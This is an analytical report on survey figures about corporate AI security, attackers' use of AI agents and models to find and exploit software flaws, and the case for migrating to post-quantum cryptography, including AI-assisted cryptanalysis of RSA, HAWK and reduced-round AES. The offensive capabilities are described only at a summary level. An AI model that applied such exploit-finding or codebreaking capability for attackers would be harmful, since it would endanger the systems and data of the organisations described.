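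SandboxAQ sponsored the survey, and the research firm GLG collected answers in April 2025 from 102 senior security leaders in the US and the EU. They came from highly regulated sectors such as finance, healthcare and telecoms. The survey covered their use of AI, confidence, worries about particular threats, existing protections and spending plans. SandboxAQ's announcement doesn't include the wording of the question behind the 6%.

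An "AI plan" is a much lower bar than a comprehensive AI-native strategy. In SandboxAQ's *The AI Security Confidence Gap* (2025), the company describes a five-level scale of its own and presents the 6% as organizations that have "successfully achieved AI-native security". A company could have rules for chatbots and regular reviews of its agents and still fall short of that. Manzano went even further than Hidary when he told Help Net Security that just 6% had "any kind of AI security controls". SandboxAQ's other results contradict him:

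| What organizations had in place | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI-native security strategy | 6% | SandboxAQ |
| Dedicated AI security team | 10% | SandboxAQ |
| Full AI-specific security assessment | 28% | SandboxAQ |
| Dedicated tools for exposed credentials in AI systems | 39% | SandboxAQ |
| Process for assessing AI tools before deployment | 64% | World Economic Forum |

A tool for managing exposed credentials is clearly a security control, and 39% had one.

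The sample is also small, and 6% of 102 is only six people. Even if GLG had picked the respondents at random from all such companies, the true share could easily be from 3% to 12%.

The Forum's survey is more recent and larger, with 804 respondents in 92 countries, according to AB magazine. It found that 64% assess AI tools before using them, up from 37% a year earlier, including 24% who assess a tool only once. Having a process is easier than having a comprehensive strategy, so both surveys could be right. Together they suggest that most organizations do something about AI security, few do everything SandboxAQ recommends, and about a third don't check AI tools before using them. That last figure is a good reason for concern, and Hidary would have done better to quote it.

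SandboxAQ also found that 77% of the security leaders felt confident about defending against AI threats. The company interprets this as overconfidence, which may be right, but the standard behind its 6% figure could also be too strict.

### How attackers use AI

The best-known case of an AI-run intrusion is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI agents against roughly 30 targets around the world, and that the AI handled 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. Hidary cited the campaign at Davos, and it supports his claim that attackers can automate intrusions. The 80–90% figure doesn't measure how many of the break-ins succeeded.

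Anthropic's Mythos models then showed how cheaply AI can find new ways to break into computer systems. KQED (2026) reported that in April 2026 the company gave a limited version to about 40 technology companies so that they could find and fix flaws. According to PostQuantum, Anthropic ran Mythos about a thousand times over the code of OpenBSD, an operating system, and got several dozen findings for less than $20,000, or a few hundred dollars each. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, and worked out how to exploit it to take full control of a machine without logging in.

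An attacker who can exploit a flaw like that doesn't need an agent's credentials. Rotating keys wouldn't keep the attacker out, so the owner has to install a patch. Mythos therefore supports Hidary's general alarm about AI much more than it supports the case for AQtive Guard.

It is harder to tell how much ordinary criminals use such abilities. Joshua Saxe, formerly Meta's technical lead for AI security and now co-founder of a security company, told ChinaTalk that attackers still rely mostly on known bugs and on tricking people. In a March 2026 survey of 302 security chiefs by BCG and GLG, 35% reported AI-enabled attacks with a significant operational or financial impact, though victims can't always tell whether an attacker used AI. Better data may come from President Trump's AI task force, which has discussed getting critical industries to report AI-powered attacks, according to *Trump AI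 task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026).

### Whether AI favors attackers or defenders

SandboxAQ argues that defenders must use AI. In its April 2025 release, the company said attacks now "evolve faster than traditional security measures can respond". Manzano made the same case at the Black Hat security conference that August, calling for defenses that work at "machine speed" (SC Media, *SandboxAQ launches AI security platform at Black Hat*, 2025).

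Sergej Epp, security chief at the cloud security company Sysdig, says in Techzine's *AI gives attackers superpowers, so defenders must use it too* that attackers took a year and a half to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2020 and now take hours. A bank that needs two weeks to test a patch can't keep up. Epp also sells security software, but *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reports a similar warning from three other prominent figures in the field, who said AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them.

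Saxe disagrees. He thinks AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers, mainly because a software maker can search its own code for flaws before releasing it. He told ChinaTalk that defenders had fixed tens of thousands of flaws with AI's help, including thousands that Google found, he thinks in its Chrome browser. AI could also investigate the many alarms from a large network, a job for which even the biggest companies have only dozens of people. The espionage campaign also supports his view, because Anthropic used AI to detect and stop it, as The Wall Street Journal's *AI Can Help Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) points out.

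But Saxe doesn't expect this to hold everywhere. He estimates that coding agents have made software engineers perhaps three times as productive and could do the same for criminals. He suggests that policymakers give equal weight to three futures, in which cybercrime stays the same, gets somewhat worse or grows dramatically.

Attackers have the advantage for now, according to The Cipher Brief. Finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone installs the fix, and county water utilities, regional hospitals and school districts may leave their systems unpatched for years. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* adds that AI gives average criminals skills that used to be rare, but will probably help defenders too.

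Much of this disagreement comes from considering different victims. Saxe's best example is Google, which can find a flaw, fix it and send the update to its users, so AI probably favors the defender there. The Cipher Brief describes places where nobody has time to do any of that, such as a water utility, and there AI probably favors the attacker. Saxe agrees that such places are often the ones attacked.

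This matters for Hidary's advice because the customers he talks about are banks, stock exchanges and the Pentagon. They have the staff to act on what AQtive Guard finds, and they face attackers who might well go after an agent's login, so automated monitoring and key rotation seem worth having. Even for them, some of the best protection needs no AI, such as the $100 limit on refunds, which works however fast the thief is.

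A water utility has more basic problems. PostQuantum predicts that organizations will spend millions on specialized products and leave their default passwords unchanged. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, argued in remarks quoted in FIA's *Easterly* (2025) that the underlying trouble is "a software quality problem" and not a cybersecurity one. She wants vendors to be liable for insecure products, and she thinks AI could make it affordable to rewrite the old code that critical infrastructure runs on. The utility may not have any AI agents, and even if it does, that would help it more than a list of them.

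## Quantum computers, AI codebreaking and the case for replacing encryption now

Hidary argues for replacing encryption now because attackers are already collecting encrypted data that a quantum computer may be able to read while it is still sensitive. He also argues that migration takes too long to put off until such a computer exists. Even a bank that limits its agents' logins, patches its software and renews its certificates on time could lose its secrets if someone copies its encrypted traffic and decrypts it later.

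The fullest version of the argument is *Transitioning organizations to post-quantum cryptography* (Joseph, Misoczki and colleagues, 2022), published in Nature. Hidary was one of its ten authors, six of whom worked at SandboxAQ and four at Google. That November he wrote a shorter and more alarming version for The Economist, *Jack Hidary says you can’t afford to ignore quantum computing* (2022).

### Stealing data now and reading it later

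In a store now, decrypt later (SNDL) attack, an attacker with access to a cable records the whole conversation between the phone and the bank's server, including the public values from the handshake. The attacker can't read the recording today, but with a large enough quantum computer could run Shor's algorithm on those values, recover the session key and read everything. Changing the bank's encryption in the meantime would not protect the old recording.

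Hidary wrote in The Economist that these attacks "are being perpetrated right now", and predicted "submarine decryptions", in which stolen data surfaces years later without warning. Joseph and colleagues also call SNDL an active threat. Neither article names a victim. The best public support is an advisory of 2 December 2026 in which the NSA warned that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information", according to Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). The NSA is in a good position to know, but it gives no examples either. Examples would be hard to find, because copying traffic leaves no trace in it and the thief can't use the contents until later. The claim is plausible, especially for governments, but outsiders can't really check it. It is less convincing for the criminal groups Hidary also mentions, which would have to wait years and then get time on a very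 expensive machine.

A quantum computer also wouldn't decrypt every recording at once. Modern connections use a new key for each session, so the thief would have to break them one at a time. When Hidary was writing, the best-known estimate was eight hours per RSA key. At that speed one machine could break about 1,100 keys a year, so its owner would probably start with the recordings of diplomats and weapons designers. But some older systems protect every session with the same long-term RSA key, and breaking that key would expose years of recordings.

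### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the timing question to an inequality, which is also the basis of Organisation A's exposure score:

X + Y > Z

X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years the migration will take, and Z is the number of years until Q-Day. If X + Y is greater than Z, some of the data will still be sensitive when a quantum computer can read it.

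For the bank's customer records, X is 20 and Y is 3. If Q-Day is ten years away, 20 + 3 exceeds 10 by 13, which is the number of years' worth of traffic that would still be sensitive on Q-Day. The bank has already sent ten of those 13 years' worth, and no migration can protect that traffic if someone recorded it. The bank will send the other three years' worth while it migrates. If it waits two years before starting, the total rises to 15.

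The table gives the same figure for three kinds of data and three possible Q-Days, counting from the end of 2026.

| Data | Secrecy + migration (years) | Q-Day in 2030 | Q-Day in 2036 | Q-Day in 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 2 + 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Merger plans | 7 + 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Customer records | 20 + 3 | 19 | 13 | 3 |

Only the merger plans' safety from SNDL depends on which Q-Day forecast is right. The payment data is safe even with the earliest date, and the customer records are at risk even with the latest. A bank that holds 20-year secrets therefore doesn't need to know when Q-Day will come before it starts replacing its encryption.

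Joseph and colleagues gave the simpler rule that anyone whose data keeps its value for more than five years should consider PQC immediately. If migration takes three years, that amounts to assuming Q-Day was eight years away, which in 2022 meant 2030.

A thief can't forge a signature until the quantum computer exists, so for signatures X is effectively zero and the bank only has to finish migrating before Q-Day. Joseph and colleagues therefore generally put key agreement first. For systems that are hard to update, such as vehicles, they put secure signatures first because the maker can then use them to deliver later updates safely.

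Hidary has extended his warning to Bitcoin and Ethereum, both on theCUBE and in a Fox Business interview that SandboxAQ (2026) summarized. A thief with a quantum computer could work out a Bitcoin owner's private key and sign away the coins. Bitcoin's transactions are already public, so there is little to decrypt, and the risk depends mainly on whether migration (Y) takes longer than the arrival of a capable quantum computer (Z). Y could be long because so many independent users and operators would have to switch.

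### When Q-Day might come

In The Economist, Hidary wrote that decryption could be feasible "as soon as 2030" and credited this earliest date to the US Department of Homeland Security. In a less alarming 2021 survey cited in the Nature article, just over half of the experts thought a quantum computer would more likely than not break today's public-key methods within 15 years, or by 2036.

In 2022, Joseph and colleagues wrote that a quantum computer would need about 20 million noisy qubits to break RSA-2048. Qubits are the quantum counterpart of bits, and noisy ones make errors, so a computer needs many of them to produce one reliable qubit. In 2025 the Google researcher Craig Gidney brought the estimate below one million, as *Is RSA broken?* (2026) notes, though the calculation would take most of a week instead of eight hours. This twentyfold cut came from better methods, not new hardware.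 Elliptic-curve cryptography may well be broken before RSA, because its keys are much shorter and Shor's algorithm needs fewer reliable qubits for a shorter key.

The size of the numbers factored so far is a poor guide to when quantum computers could break RSA. Sceptics can point out that *Is RSA broken?* lists 21 as the largest number anyone has factored on a quantum computer with Shor's algorithm, while an RSA-2048 key has 617 digits. But the hard part is building enough reliable qubits, and a team that managed it could go from factoring tiny numbers to breaking real keys with few sizes in between.

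Official deadlines are getting close, but they aren't forecasts of when quantum computers will break encryption. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Otto reports that CNSA 2.0, the NSA's rules for national security systems, has a deadline of 1 January 2027. Agencies set these dates early because they expect some organizations to miss them.

With about four years left, 2030 still looks like a reasonable date for a cautious bank to plan around, but it is probably not the most likely date for Q-Day. On theCUBE in 2026, Hidary himself gave no year and said that Q-Day depended on progress in scale and error correction.

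He has been more consistent about urgency. In 2022 he called the next two years "critical" and 2023 "pivotal", and in 2026 he told Fox Business that "now is the critical moment". Warnings repeated over four years don't help a bank much in deciding what to do this quarter, and the bank would do better to put its own numbers into Mosca's inequality.

### How long migration takes, and whether it needs new hardware

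Joseph and colleagues support the third premise with history. Researchers proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in the 1980s, but it took more than two decades to become widespread, even though it was more efficient than RSA. NIST announced the competition for a new hash function, SHA-3, in 2007 and picked the winner in 2012, but few systems had adopted it by 2021.

An urgent migration could probably be faster than these examples. Nobody had to hurry to adopt elliptic curves or SHA-3, because their predecessors, RSA and SHA-2, still worked. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), in a joint statement on 5 December, said they were bringing their migrations forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. But both are young companies with a lot of engineers. A bank with 30-year-old mainframes and hundreds of suppliers will take longer, and may have to wait for its slowest supplier.

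Hidary said in 2022 that the migration needs no new hardware, which makes the job sound easier. He was right about most phones, laptops and servers, because their encryption runs mainly in software that an update can replace.

The flat claim that no hardware is involved was wrong, because some devices have the algorithm built into a chip. For example, an industrial controller may check the signature on every update before installing it. If the checking circuit handles only RSA, the controller will reject an update signed with ML-DSA, and someone has to replace the chip or the whole controller. The error matters most for infrastructure, where Y is already long. The Nature article that Hidary co-wrote, published that same spring, warns that cars, planes, trains and ships can stay in service for 20 or 30 years, and that cryptography in specialized hardware may be impossible to change during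 the product's life. By November, in The Economist, he was listing systems built into cars, ships and planes separately from the 20 billion devices that need software upgrades.

### How AI changes the threat

McLaughlin's analogy of ordinary burglars and one with a quantum key is a bit too gloomy, since a quantum computer shouldn't be able to break AES or the new standards. It also leaves out a burglar who studies how a good lock works and finds a faster way to pick it, which AI can now help with too.

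AI helps attackers by finding mistakes in the code that implements encryption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its Mythos Preview model found errors in several major cryptographic libraries. The algorithms were sound, but programmers had implemented them incorrectly. Moving to post-quantum cryptography (PQC) wouldn't solve this problem, because a programmer can make a mistake with ML-KEM as easily as with RSA. Fixing these errors requires patching the libraries.

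Better codebreaking is more serious because it can weaken an algorithm that everyone has implemented correctly. It may not need a quantum computer, so it could make recorded traffic readable before Q-Day. Z in Mosca's inequality should therefore be the time until an attacker can break the encryption by any method.

AI can also help quantum attackers directly. The lattice attack Claude produced in November is an algorithm for a quantum computer, so researchers can use today's AI to prepare for a machine nobody has built. AI-run intrusions could also make it cheaper to steal the encrypted data that attackers would later decrypt.

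### What AI has weakened so far

The clearest advance against RSA came on 19 September 2026, when Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026). Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips (GPUs). According to Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026), the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which works out to roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once.

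The software uses a method called the general number field sieve, which looks for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number being factored. For 55, the squares of 8 and 3 work, because 64 and 9 both leave remainder 9. The factors are the difference between 8 and 3, which is 5, and their sum, which is 11. For large numbers, finding a suitable pair takes an enormous search. Claude helped the search run faster on modern chips but didn't change the underlying mathematics.

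RSA-2048 is still far out of reach of this method. *Is RSA broken?* extrapolates that it is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. At that rate, factoring it would take about a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs. Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) also judges RSA-2048 to be beyond ordinary computers.

Keys of 1,024 bits are at greater risk. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the agents, working with cryptographers, had found ways to use less computation both to forge signatures made with such keys and to factor the keys. Neither result threatened keys of 2,048 bits or more. The bank with a 1,024-bit key on its payment gateway has good reason to replace that key now, without waiting for a post-quantum plan.

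Claude's attack on HAWK was more original. HAWK is a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition for additional standards. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who wasn't a lattice specialist. The model found a hidden symmetry in the lattice behind HAWK. Earlier researchers had shown that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but not that anyone could find one.

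The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it cuts the expected work from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break. Doubling the keys would restore the lost security but make HAWK less compact, and compactness was its main attraction. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, says HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme. No one had deployed HAWK, and the attack doesn't apply to ML-DSA or other NIST candidates.

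The AES result sounds worse but matters less, because Claude improved an attack on a version of AES-128 that scrambles data in seven rounds instead of the full ten. Part of the older attack had to try 256 possible values. Claude found a way to compare data that gives the same answer whichever value is right, so the attacker can skip that guess. After accounting for other changes that save or add work, Anthropic estimates that the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

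The attack is still impractical. The attacker would first have to get the bank to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages with the same key, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages per second. Full AES has three more rounds and remains unbroken.

A cryptographer's blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains why AI may do better against public-key methods than against ciphers like AES. A cipher's designers can make it as messy as they like, which leaves little structure to exploit. A public-key method needs a neat mathematical shortcut that only the key's owner can use, and an attacker may find another way to it. According to the post, the HAWK attack mostly combined known tools. Relatively few people have worked on these problems, so there may be more such attacks to find.

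### What the December warnings mean for RSA-2048

By late November 2026, rumors were spreading that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, and Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing the claim, according to Tangermann's *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (2026). A few days later, the US government confirmed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. It named no algorithm and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Stone's *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (2026).

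Anthropic and OpenAI then said they had each found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a patch to one program won't remove them. The companies said they are withholding their methods and that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing. In a post that Tsai quotes, he advised people to assume the problem covers "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography".

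Nobody has publicly broken RSA-2048. But the estimate that doing so would take a trillion GPU-years assumes that the best attack is the published one, and this is now much less certain. A bank can't calculate Z, the time left, from a secret result, but it can reasonably assume that Z is shorter than the quantum forecasts suggest. NIST (2026) tells organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their transition, starting with high-risk systems.

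These events support Hidary's advice better than his reasoning. He told organizations to hurry because of quantum computers, but AI research on the mathematics of current encryption partly prompted the most urgent official warning so far.

### Why new attacks favor crypto-agility

If AI can weaken HAWK, a bank might wonder whether to wait until the new standards have proved secure. The question is reasonable because the lattice attack targets the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

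The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 experts, examined that attack in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards. Its advantage grows as each block of the lattice gets larger, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size fixed and add more blocks to increase security. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack and doesn't know whether it will ever threaten the standards in practice. The group still recommends migrating, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources.

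The bank can use the new methods alongside the old ones. In a hybrid key agreement, the phone and the server create one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then combine them into a single session key, so an attacker has to break both. Joseph and colleagues recommended this in 2022 as a way to start before NIST had finished its standards. After the December warnings, the elliptic-curve half may offer less protection than it did then. CIRG encourages hybrids whose parts rest on different mathematics, which could mean pairing ML-KEM with a code-based method such as HQC.

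Hybrids give the bank more time, but it also needs crypto-agility in case a method fails. In an agile system, each program calls a central library to sign a file and the security team chooses the algorithm in one setting, whereas in an inflexible system a programmer writes "sign this with RSA-2048" in hundreds of places. Joseph and colleagues add that databases and protocols must also handle different sizes. An RSA-2048 signature is 256 bytes and the smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420, so a database field built for the RSA signature will cut off the ML-DSA one.

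Hidary partly predicted this in his Inside Quantum Technology interview, where he said that the "single protocol world of RSA" would give way to "a multi-protocol world". His description of the existing world was too simple, since elliptic curves were already common, as he mentioned himself. But the prediction has held up well, because NIST's new methods rest on several kinds of mathematics. The interviewer had just asked him about Rainbow, a candidate signature scheme that researchers had broken in a little over 50 hours. Another candidate, SIKE, was later broken in an hour on a laptop, and the attack on HAWK came after that. Given that record, it would be rash to build a system that can use only one new algorithm.

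But a bank's system isn't agile just because it supports several algorithms, since all of them could be written permanently into its programs. Supporting more algorithms also creates a risk, because an attacker may be able to trick two machines into choosing the weakest one they share. The bank therefore has to switch off old methods as well as add new ones. It can test whether it is ready by replacing ML-DSA with the hash-based signature standard in a copy of one system and seeing what stops working.
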